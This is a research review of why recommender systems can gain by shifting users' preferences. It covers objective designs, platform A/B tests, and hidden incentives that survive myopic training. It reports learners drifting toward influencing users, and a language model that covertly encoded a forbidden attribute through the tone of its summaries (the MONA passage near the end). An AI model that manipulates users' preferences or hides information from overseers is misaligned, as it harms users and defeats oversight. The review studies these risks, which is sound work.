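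A process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions that the person could come to have. The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he becomes a believer, while the converted Bob always wants it. Adding the person's preferences to the state does not remove the ambiguity, because designers still need a rule for which preferences to use when scoring each step.

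Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Who or what judges each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | It pays for changing people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It ignores earlier objections, so it favours converting Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock people in, or leave them miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
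| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still push people off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with preferences required to follow their natural course | It often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | It can still favour clickbait, and gives up capability |
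| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers declare correct | It needs a contestable value judgement, and can still push people away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | It often leaves inaction as the only option |

The 2022 penalised objective combines the objectives in the real-time, initial and natural-shift rows. It can fail in any of the ways they can, though each term moderates the others. It weakens the incentive to influence users but doesn't remove it, because it still rewards current engagement.

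A system scored by undisturbed preferences can still disturb them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but being one would not make him happy, and he would come to dislike it. An assistant scored by his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every further step at −10. Scoring by natural-shift preferences leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

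In a causal influence diagram analysis, the change in Derek would count as a side effect, since the assistant gains nothing from his new dislike of poetry. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive to influence preferences whenever every optimal policy changes how they develop, compared with inaction. They prefer it because it also covers harm even when no objective rewards it.

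With ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues try to avoid choosing between versions of a person. A policy passes only if every possible version rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. ParetoUD then selects a passing policy that can't be replaced by another that some version rates higher and no version rates lower. This allows influence as long as no version of the person would object. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good actions available, designers should reconsider whether to build it. That standard is demanding for a recommender, since almost any feed will displease some version of a user.

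A better formula would not be enough to resolve this difficulty. The 2024 paper also uses Bob's numbers to describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana objects to the nudge, while energised Diana approves of it, even for the times when she is tired. Someone might reasonably side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both.

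Weighing versions of a person against each other also assumes that their ratings share a scale. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute this. If Bob's two selves knew how the system would use their ratings, each could exaggerate to outweigh the other. The 2022 experiments avoid the problem by giving all preference vectors the same length, so every version of a user has the same range of possible engagement. This modelling choice makes the sum well defined, but it provides no evidence that real people's ratings are comparable over time.

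### Judging how preferences change, and budgeting how far

Another approach is to ask how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on aligning AI with people's changing moral judgements, distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which a system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A change that reflects someone's well-formed preferences would count as legitimate, while a judgement made without considering all the information presented might not. The 2022 distance measure can't make this distinction. One user might become keener on a topic because of an excellent documentary, and another because of repetition. If their engagement rises equally far above the baseline, they add the same amount to the penalty. To treat them differently, designers would need to know what caused each change, which clicks alone rarely reveal.

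Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting influence instead of charging for every bit of it. They consider ParetoUD too conservative, because inaction always satisfies it and it would often recommend nothing else. In their scheme, a system may pursue the user's estimated well-being as long as it stays within a budget. Let θₜ be the user's preferences at step t, π the system's policy, π₀ a baseline policy and d a measure of distance. The gap at step t is

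Δₜ = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The sum of the gaps over all steps must not exceed a total budget B, and no single gap may exceed a cap δ. Designers choose the baseline to suit the setting. For an educational system, it could be a human tutor, so that a student who learns as much as the tutor would have taught uses none of the budget. This baseline answers the objection about welcome growth better than random lessons would, but it requires designers to predict what the tutor would have achieved.

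Because the budget adds up the gaps at each step, a lasting change keeps using it. A gap of 0.1 that persists for 30 steps uses 3 units of the budget, even if the user's preferences shifted only once. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a policy could reach the cap in its first step.

The gap also compares average preferences. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. Across a mixed population, a policy that does this could leave the average unchanged, and the gap would then show no influence. To detect these shifts, designers would have to calculate the gap separately for each user. The distance in the 2022 paper avoids this problem because it compares each user's engagement with that user's own baseline before averaging.

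Kanwal and Tran recognise that a no-intervention baseline fails when someone's existing preferences already reflect harm, as with addiction or discrimination, so they combine the budget with other constraints. One requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not grow on average. This takes some account of how a preference changed, since it would count against a recommender that built an interest on false claims. Another limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back at the end of the period. The converted Bob would easily pass this second test, so it protects users only in combination with the limits on influence and on false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch without experiments, and leave open the size of the budget, the distance measure and the baseline.

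## The case that planning serves users better than myopic optimisation

Researchers at YouTube, Spotify and the Chinese video company Kuaishou mostly see a longer horizon as a way to fix myopic recommenders, rather than as something to restrain with penalties and budgets. They argue that a recommender serves people badly if it considers only the next click, and that planning lets it account for boredom, lasting interest and the risk that someone leaves.

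### What immediate reward leaves out

Ie and colleagues call myopic prediction limiting because it rules out useful trade-offs. A system that models the effects of its recommendations can give up some engagement now to learn what a user likes or to leave them more satisfied. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a similar problem at Spotify, where the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. A myopic system ranks shows by the chance of a first listen, so it can place a show with a catchy title above one the user would have listened to regularly.

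Clickbait is the extreme case. Maystre and colleagues cite earlier research that scored articles on news sites by how likely people were to click on them and how likely they were to click on something else after reading them. Clickbait scores well on the first measure and badly on the second, which a myopic policy ignores.

Myopic systems also explore too little. Recommending an unfamiliar topic usually lowers engagement today, and the information gained is useful only later, so it has no value to a policy with γ = 0. Engineers often add random recommendations to compensate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2019 YouTube experiment in which including data from a 5% slice of randomised traffic in training raised watch time by 0.07%, compared with training on the same amount of data without the randomised traffic.

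### Satiation: why resting a topic can pay

People tire of a topic, and a rest restores their interest. Suppose a user clicks on a football clip with probability 0.7 if the previous clip was about something else, and 0.3 if it was also football. The user clicks on a cooking clip with probability 0.25, whatever the previous clip was.

A myopic policy shows football first. At the second step, football's chance of a click has fallen to 0.3, but that is still higher than the other topic's 0.25, so the policy keeps showing football. Over six steps it gets 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.2 expected clicks. A planner with γ = 1 can get 2.9 by alternating between the topics and finishing with two football clips in a row, since the last choice affects no later clicks.

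The myopic policy's estimate of 0.3 correctly includes the user's boredom. Showing cooking would reduce expected clicks by 0.05 now and increase them by 0.4 at the next step, but the policy takes only the immediate loss into account.

Resting football is worthwhile when 0.4γ exceeds 0.05, which means γ must be above 0.125. In the earlier calculation, provoking the strong-left user increased total reward only if γ exceeded about 0.885. Both thresholds depend on made-up numbers, but a plausible reason for the gap is that boredom passes quickly, while a change of opinion takes many steps to make up for the reward lost at first. A platform could therefore try a fairly short horizon if it wanted to avoid boring people without rewarding the policy for slowly changing their opinions.

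### Departure: when one bad recommendation ends the session

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, study a recommender that faces anonymous users who may leave. It has no record of the individual, but it has the share of each user type in the population and the probability that each type likes each category of content. A session runs as follows:

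1. The system recommends a category.
2. If the user likes it, the system earns a reward of 1, updates its estimate of the user's type and makes another recommendation.
3. If the user dislikes it, the system earns nothing and the user leaves.

The value of a policy is the expected number of likes before the user leaves. If b is the system's current belief about the user's type, p the probability of a like and b′ the belief after a like, then

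V(b) = p(1 + V(b′))

The probability p acts as the discount factor, because every later like depends on the user staying past this step.

Their worked example has two equally common types of user and two categories:

| | Type 1 likes it | Type 2 likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The myopic policy shows category 2, which has the higher average. A like makes type 2 very slightly more probable, so the policy shows category 2 again, and continues until the user leaves. The optimal policy shows category 1 throughout. If a user likes every recommendation with the same probability p, the expected number of likes is p/(1 − p), which gives these results:

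| Expected likes | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic policy | 3.76 | 4.26 | 4.01 |
| Optimal policy | 19.00 | 0.11 | 9.56 |

Planning more than doubles the average achieved by the myopic policy. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that planning can outperform the myopic policy by an arbitrarily large factor, and conclude that the recommender systems they study need careful planning.

The results for each user type complicate the claim that planning serves users better. Nine in ten type 2 users leave after the first recommendation, and the whole gain comes from type 1 users who stay much longer. In the example used to prove the general result, the better policy repeatedly shows a category that half the users never like. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average "social welfare", but a platform that aimed to serve each group would also need to limit how badly any group could do.

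However, recommendations in this model cannot change users' preferences. The planner gains only by learning a user's type and keeping them on the platform, so planning can outperform myopic optimisation even when there is no incentive to influence users. The advantage also comes mostly early in a session. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that, if types and categories are distinct enough, the optimal policy becomes myopic once the system is nearly certain of the user's type. A platform with years of data on someone would therefore gain less from this kind of planning.

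The model exaggerates how readily users leave, because real people often stay after a recommendation they dislike, as Keinan and Ben-Porat acknowledge. Their experiments compare how quickly different algorithms find the optimal policy, so their evidence for planning is mathematical.

### How engineers lengthen the horizon

A designer can in principle lengthen the horizon by raising γ, but the effect of one recommendation on months of behaviour is very hard to detect. Maystre and colleagues compare detecting this effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's lifetime health. In addition, separate teams run the home page, search and playlists, and each usually optimises for immediate results. Engineers therefore add longer-term estimates to existing myopic systems.

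One way is to learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward that follows a recommendation. Ie and colleagues kept the neural network and input data of YouTube's myopic ranker and added an output for long-term engagement. For each clicked video, the training target was the engagement it produced plus the discounted value of the slate at the user's next homepage visit. Since visits are irregular, they discounted by elapsed time, multiplying the later reward by

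γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

where t₁ and t₂ are the times of the two visits and c sets the time scale. If γ is 0.9 and c is one day, engagement a week later counts for about 48% of engagement now.

To avoid learning a value for every possible slate, they calculated each slate's value from the click probabilities and long-term values of its items. This works if only the items people consume affect their later behaviour. Such a learner gives an unclicked video no credit for what the user does next. The backlash in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did not depend on clicks, so the learner would miss part of it.

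Spotify's value function is narrower. For podcasts that a user has never tried, Maystre and colleagues rank by

score = P × (1 + S)

where P is the probability of a listen today and S is the expected number of later days, within about two months, on which the user returns to the same show. A show with a 10% chance of a listen and one expected return day scores 0.20. A show with a 6% chance and five return days scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even though a myopic system would put it second. Spotify estimates S from people who discovered the show more than 60 days earlier. In illustrative tests, building in this structure reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with more generic methods.

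Another approach is a retention reward, which the system receives when users come back. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier short-video system, RLUR, that adjusts how much each kind of predicted feedback counts in the ranking. Long-term rewards are rare and delayed, so RLUR's designers added intermediate rewards.

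Li and colleagues' system, built at Kuaishou, plans over the relationship between one viewer and one author. It has separate rewards for clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts (payments from viewers to authors). About 3% of its training examples include a click and only 0.01% include a gift, so the system learns the four values together and uses the common signals to help estimate the rare ones. It outputs a weight that raises or lowers an author's existing ranking score.

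Designers can also train on a surrogate, a short-term signal chosen because it predicts a long-term outcome. Medical trials use surrogates when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Maystre and colleagues cite a video service that tested five: diversity, repeated consumption, high-quality consumption, persistent topics and repeat visits to particular pages. Training on them improved some longer-term outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), also from Spotify, applies this idea to podcasts. Its reward model predicts long-term engagement while feedback is still arriving, so the system avoids the long wait for the full outcome. The researchers tested it on records of real podcast listening.

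A recommender can choose one step at a time and still optimise for a distant outcome if its reward is a surrogate for that outcome. For example, if its "immediate" reward is a forecast of the next two months, setting the discount factor γ to zero would do little to shorten its horizon.

### What happened in live tests

Rawat, Li and colleagues, Maystre and colleagues, and Ie and colleagues report the following randomised tests on real users:

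| Test | Baseline | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube homepage, 2019 | Myopic production ranker | Three weeks | Higher engagement time per session, shown only in a chart |
| YouTube REINFORCE recommender, 2019 | Previous REINFORCE version | Five days of results plotted | Watch time +0.85%; videos viewed −0.16% |
| Spotify banner | Highest chance of an immediate listen | One week of recommendations, 60 days of follow-up | Minutes with the recommended show +81%; days with the show +32% |
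| Spotify podcast shelf | Highest chance of an immediate listen | Nine weeks | All podcast minutes in week 8 +1.7% |
| Kwai live streams, 2024 | Standard ranking model | July to October | Revenue +38.64%; weekly gift-givers +5.37% |
| Kuaishou short videos, 2024 | Unspecified | November to December | Watch time +0.131%; weekly retention +0.021% |

The two YouTube tests are now mainly of historical interest, and only the homepage test isolates planning. There, Ie and colleagues changed only the ranker's measure of engagement, from immediate to long-term. The other test used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely if high reward followed them. The 0.85% gain in that test came from training the policy to fill a set of 16 videos instead of finding the single best one. Rawat notes that the YouTube team did not vary the discount factor, so the result does not show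 that a longer horizon helped.

Spotify's tests are the clearest evidence in favour of planning. In the banner test, each user received one personalised recommendation, chosen from 3 to 74 Spotify-exclusive shows that editors had picked for the user's market. The long-term and myopic policies often chose different shows. Fewer people in the long-term group than in the myopic group tried the recommended show, but they spent far more time with it over the next two months. Median listening also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans do not explain the difference.

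The shelf test used the same method to choose from tens of thousands of eligible shows for a row of recommendations that people saw whenever they opened the home screen. Its 1.7% gain was in all podcast listening in the app, whereas the 81% gain was in listening to one show. The number of people who found at least one lasting new podcast rose by 5.4%. The benefit took weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it.

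Kuaishou's results are harder to interpret. On Kwai, one of its apps, the 95% confidence interval for the revenue gain runs from 13% to 60%. Revenue also rose much more than the number of people giving gifts. If gifts account for the revenue, the average giver spent about 32% more.

The gains on short videos were tiny. Li and colleagues say that a 0.02% rise in retention means millions of additional active users, but even on an app with 5 billion users, 0.02% is only one million. In an offline test with simulated users, their method had produced more than six times the watch time of a standard ranking model.

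A long planning horizon can follow a product instead of the user. Rawat describes a one-week test in 2021 of a system that planned over the early life of new products on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The products' page views were 8.67% higher, and the value of goods sold 18.03% higher, than under ranking by predicted clicks.

Spotify now uses its method in several parts of its app, but Rawat found in March 2026 that live uses of reinforcement learning were still rare and poorly documented outside games, robotics and language models. Platforms that plan usually give the planner a narrow role, such as suggesting candidates, ordering one shelf or adjusting a score, and leave the rest of the system largely unchanged.

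### Does more engagement mean better service?

None of these tests measured preferences or wellbeing. Both YouTube tests measured viewing, both Spotify tests measured listening, and the Taobao test measured page views and sales. The Kwai test counted gifts, revenue, new followers and lasting viewer–author relationships, and the Kuaishou test measured viewing, app use and return visits. Li and colleagues report "user satisfaction" in their simulation but define it as session length, watch time and click rate.

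All these numbers can rise because a system has found what people like, or because it has changed people to suit what it shows. The two are closely linked, as a screening tool that Rawat describes illustrates. Facebook's Horizon platform, which runs reinforcement learning for uses such as notifications, first uses this tool to check whether planning is worth attempting. Planning can help only if some feature of the user's state both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward.

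That is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's condition for an incentive to influence users. The feature might be harmless, such as boredom with football or awareness that a podcast exists, or it might be a political opinion. Engagement data alone cannot show which of these a planner has exploited.

Platform researchers can reply that returning is better evidence of value than clicking, because people click on a headline before they can find out that it misled them, while a listener who regrets a podcast can stop listening. Maystre and colleagues treat the choice to return as a sign of enjoyment. A myopic policy would also change users' tastes.

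Spotify's design strengthens this reply. Its score counts days of listening, so a six-hour binge adds no more than a short listen. The score also takes the user's current tastes as given and leaves out any effect a recommendation has on listening to other shows. The system therefore can't raise its score by changing a user's tastes so that they enjoy the rest of the catalogue more.

The banner test also suggests that better matching explains most of the gain. A single recommendation can do little to lead people through a series of steps. People who found a show through the banner returned about as often as the model predicted, and Spotify had trained that model on people who discovered shows anywhere in the app, including through search. The banner's listeners therefore seem to have behaved much like people who found the shows in other ways.

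But a podcast can get a high score either by suiting its listeners or by converting them. If a conspiracy show and a history show bring people back equally often, they get the same value for S. If a show converted Bob, his frequent returns would raise its score. Editors had vetted every show in the banner test, which reduced this risk, but the shelf drew on a much larger catalogue.

The reply is weakest for Kwai, whose system earns reward when viewers send money to streamers. Higher spending per giver could reflect either deeper enjoyment or compulsive use. Li and colleagues could have begun to separate the two by asking heavy givers whether they were glad to have spent the money, or by checking whether they later tried to cut back.

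## Whether myopic training removes the incentive to influence users

Setting the discount factor γ to zero removes later reward from the training objective, and changing a user can raise only later reward. In tests on very small problems, Krueger and colleagues found that this was enough to remove the incentive for the simplest learners. It can fail when another part of the training process selects learners by their results, and in one case it failed without any such selection.

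They call the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own outputs. If a crash predictor is trained in summer, its data shifts when snow arrives, but this shift is not auto-induced because the predictor's outputs did not cause it. A crash-warning system that works does cause a shift, because drivers heed it and crash less, but this shift is unobjectionable. In a recommender, the shift takes two forms. Covariate shift changes who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. Concept shift changes what a given user clicks on, and includes induced preference shifts.

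### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it is present but the learner behaves as though it were not, and revealed otherwise. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some readers are harder to predict. This creates an incentive to drive those readers away. The incentive is hidden from a learner trained one step at a time, because it gets no feedback about who comes back. A process that compares several such learners after a month gets that feedback, and may favour the learner that lost the unpredictable readers.

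In these terms, setting γ = 0 hides the incentive without removing it. Hiding it can be enough to keep the system from acting on it, but engineers who don't know which part of the training hides the incentive may reveal it with a change that looks harmless. In an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues identified adding meta-learning as one such change. In meta-learning, an outer loop adjusts or selects learners according to how well they perform.

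To find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden from the learner, they devised two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In each test, the learner can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, and it passes if it doesn't.

### Paying for an easier future

The supervised test has no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of 0, so the best prediction for each at the current step is 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to 0 if the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5.

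If the learner predicts c for y₂, its expected squared error on that target is

E[(y₂ − c)²] = 1 + c²

Moving c from 0 to just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes σ² from the loss at the next step. If a learner does this at every step, influence lowers its average loss when σ² exceeds about 0.25.

Plain gradient descent passes the test. It moves c down the slope of the current loss. That slope averages 2c whatever the value of σ², so the saving doesn't affect the updates, which keep pulling c back to 0.

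Krueger and colleagues then put the same learner inside population-based training, a common method for tuning learning rates and other settings. It works as follows:

1. Train a population of learners in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. Score each learner, in this test by its loss on the last step of the interval.
3. Replace the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including everything those learners have learned.
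4. Change each learner's settings slightly at random, and repeat.

The loss function stayed the same, and each learner still followed the gradient of its current loss. But with large populations, the learners often failed, probably because noise in the data sometimes pushes a learner's prediction above 0.5. That learner then faces an easier y₁, tends to score well, and gets copied.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

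The reinforcement learning test has two actions, which the paper calls "defect" and "cooperate" after the prisoner's dilemma. The learner's own previous action takes the place of the other player's move.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. A planner should cooperate if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0 the learner should defect, which counts as a pass here because "cooperating", despite the name, stands for investing in a change that raises later reward, such as a change in a user. The learner cannot observe its previous action, just as a recommender cannot observe the user's state.

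| Learner, with γ = 0 throughout | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | Passes, with almost no cooperation |
| REINFORCE inside population-based training | Often fails, especially with large populations and short intervals |
| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE as its outer loop | Can fail, but only if the interval is longer than one step |
| Q-learning alone | Fails in 10 of 30 runs, after a specially chosen start |

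The test is small enough to rerun easily, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has written code that replicates parts of it.

The third row shows the most obvious way an outer loop can defeat myopic training. The outer REINFORCE loop maximises the reward summed over the interval. If the interval covers several steps, the sum includes the later benefit of cooperating, so the outer loop steers the inner learner towards cooperating.

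Population-based training is stranger because it produces cooperation even when the interval is a single step and the score is a single reward. Krueger and colleagues give a two-step example in which five learners have all been cooperating until learner 1 switches to defecting. The later rows below, which continue the example, were calculated by hand from the reward table with no further learning, so all changes in them come from copying.

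| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 1 |
| 2 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 2 |
| 3 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 |
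| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 6 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperates: −1 | Cooperate: 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 3 |

Defection spreads to one other learner and then dies out, and from step 7 all five cooperate again, even though each score covers only one step. The scores still reflect past behavior, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and is now benefiting from it.

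### How a learner can fail without an outer loop

The Q-learner in the last row of the results had no outer loop. It kept a running average of the reward that had followed each action and usually chose the action with the higher average, exploring at random 10% of the time. Defecting would have had the higher average if the learner's past actions had been unrelated to its present ones. But the learner tended to repeat itself, so whichever action it took, it had usually taken the same one the step before. The average reward was therefore about 0 for cooperating and about −0.5 for defecting, which made cooperating look better.

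This can continue indefinitely. While the learner is mostly cooperating, an exploratory defection earns 0.5 and raises the average reward for defecting, until the learner switches to defecting. Repeated defection then earns −0.5 each time, so the average falls and the learner switches back. In the failing runs, the averages for both actions stayed near −0.07, and in the runs shown in most detail, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Runs of 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 3,000, showed the same pattern. REINFORCE avoids this problem because it draws each action almost independently of the last, so cooperating now has little association with having cooperated before.

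Krueger and colleagues produced the failure by giving the Q-learner one artificial memory of a bad defection and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behavior in a learner of this type, but it gives little indication of how often such learners fail.

The same confusion could affect a recommender that learns from its own logs. In the earlier four-step example, topic A starts with the higher chance of a click, but topic B grows on the user faster. Suppose an older system showed each user only one topic, and a new system with γ = 0 estimates each topic's click rate by averaging over those logs. It gets (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.65 for A and (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.675 for B. It therefore shows B throughout, as the planner did, because its estimate of B's immediate click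 rate includes the taste for B that earlier showings created.

A better record of the user would correct this. If the system also recorded how often each user had seen each topic, it would estimate 0.5 for a first showing of A and 0.4 for a first showing of B, and would start with A. Likewise, a Q-learner that could observe its previous action would learn that defecting yields 0.5 more reward whichever action it took before. Real recommenders record viewing history, which should reduce the problem, but they never observe the user's full state.

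### Faster drift on a simulated news site

The simulated news site that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later used to test path-specific objectives was built to find out whether the unit tests predict anything about recommenders. When a reader of type x visits and the recommender puts an article of type a at the top, two things change:

loyalty(x) ← loyalty(x) + 0.03 × interest(x, a)

interest(x, a) ← interest(x, a) + 0.003

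The simulation then rescales type x's interests to a fixed overall size, so growing interest in one topic reduces interest in the others. Each recommender learns only to predict which article the current visitor will click, and nothing in its training refers to later visits.

Krueger and colleagues compared 20 such recommenders learning separately with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and ran 20 trials of each. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the readership and readers' interests change faster, and those interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

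Greater accuracy speeds up drift even without an incentive, so the comparison has to hold accuracy constant. Below about 60% accuracy, the recommenders under population-based training caused less shift than the others, and above it they caused more. Krueger's team conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. This is reasonable evidence that selection adds to the shift beyond the effect of accuracy, but it doesn't fully separate the two, because a recommender can become more accurate by shifting its audience.

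The paper stresses that the drift was built into the experiment, which tests only whether an outer loop makes it worse. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held as long as the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which stops learners from benefiting later from reward they give up now. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the learner that replaces it there gets the benefit. Under population-based training, this puts the first learner at a double disadvantage, because it loses reward and helps a learner it competes with to be copied.

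In the unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. The worst exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping settled into mostly cooperating.

On the simulated news site, context swapping made no significant difference to the speed or extent of drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because each copy of the site develops its own mix of readers and interests, so what a recommender has learned in one copy may be wrong in the next.

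### Which outer loops real platforms have

YouTube has described one in detail. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, set out its ranking as two nested problems. In the inner one, a model learns from logged data to maximise an engineered reward. In the outer one, the aim is to find the configuration Φ (the optimiser, the network architecture and the definition of the reward) that maximises

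M(θ*(Φ))

where θ*(Φ) is the model that training produces under that configuration, and M is the set of "north star" metrics that the company ultimately cares about. Those metrics are measurable only on live users and can take days or weeks to respond.

Human engineers used to do the outer search, but the new system gives much of it to agents built on Google's Gemini language models. One agent proposes changes and checks them against logged data. The other decides once a day which candidates to try on live traffic and which experiments to stop. The agents can rewrite the reward. For example, one analysis of the logs compared watch time for videos that people shared with watch time for those they did not. Wang and colleagues report several launches on YouTube. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three similar systems from other teams, called AgentX, EvoRec and NOVA.

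In live tests, Spotify and Kuaishou also compare versions by whether users come back. A company that keeps the winning version is selecting recommenders by their later results. In the four-step example, the version that shows B would win a test that counted clicks over the whole session, by 2.7 clicks to 2.6, even if neither version planned ahead.

The claim that such selection has favoured recommenders that change people's tastes is an inference from the simulations. YouTube's case doesn't show a myopic recommender turning into a planning one, because YouTube's inner model already estimates long-term value. Selection also probably has less effect on a platform than in the unit tests. Within one training run, population-based training repeatedly copies what learners have learned, and it caused the most failures when populations were large and copying was frequent. A platform compares a few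 configurations over days or weeks and usually retrains the winner. *RecHarness* reports that such trials are costly and noisy, and that agents allowed to choose freely among possible changes have low success rates.

But a live test that lasts for weeks also gives users time to change and credits the winning version with the result, which is how the outer REINFORCE loop produced cooperation. Platforms could imitate context swapping by moving users to a different version every day, so that no version benefited from the tastes it had built up. They would then lose the ability to measure retention, which is the purpose of long tests.

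Retraining on logs is a weaker case. YouTube's agents train on the latest day's data, so the recommender's past choices do affect its training. But retraining alone doesn't compare competing learners, and it would produce behavior that looks like planning only through the kind of averaging error in the A and B example.

### What a truncated horizon leaves out

Even if a learner stays myopic, this removes only the incentive for influence that is rewarded late. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of shortening the horizon. One is that a learner with a shorter horizon can't find, in training, the kinds of influence that take several steps to carry out. Another is that some influence within its reach no longer makes up for the reward it loses before the horizon ends. In the earlier calculation with the strong-left user, one opposing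 article needed eight further recommendations to make up for the clicks it lost, so a planner that looked only seven ahead had no reason to show it.

They prove a general version of this second point for a simple case, in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon for a system scored by the person's current ratings. Shortening the horizon keeps it below the length at which influence becomes optimal, whatever that length is.

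Myopic training can also make harmful influence more likely, because a short horizon leaves out slow damage. Suppose clickbait has a 0.6 chance of a click and news 0.5, but each piece of clickbait lowers every later chance by 0.02 as the user loses trust. Clickbait gains 0.1 now and loses 0.02 at each later step. A recommender that counts fewer than five later steps prefers it, and one that counts more than five avoids it. Clickbait changes the user's preferences or beliefs however many steps the recommender counts, but a truncated objective doesn't measure the change. A team that judged the system by a short test would miss it too.

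What counts as a step also affects how much of the incentive to influence users a myopic objective removes. If one step is an entire evening's session, a system can shift the user's mood early on and be rewarded for it within the same step. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often not obvious whether a system is myopic, and they conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

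### Short horizons with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a form of short-horizon training outside recommender systems. Their method, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will prove. The agent gets its foresight from the overseer, and has no incentive to set up later rewards by means the overseer wouldn't recognise as useful. In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text, in a dataset where nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It didn't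 learn to do this when each step was trained separately with the same rewards. The behaviour returned when approval was based on having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the outcome. The method also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattery, and its designers do not recommend it for today's systems.

A recommender rewarded according to forecast retention is more like the version that failed. The forecast is trained on what users did after earlier recommendations, so it can reward the recommender for changing users.

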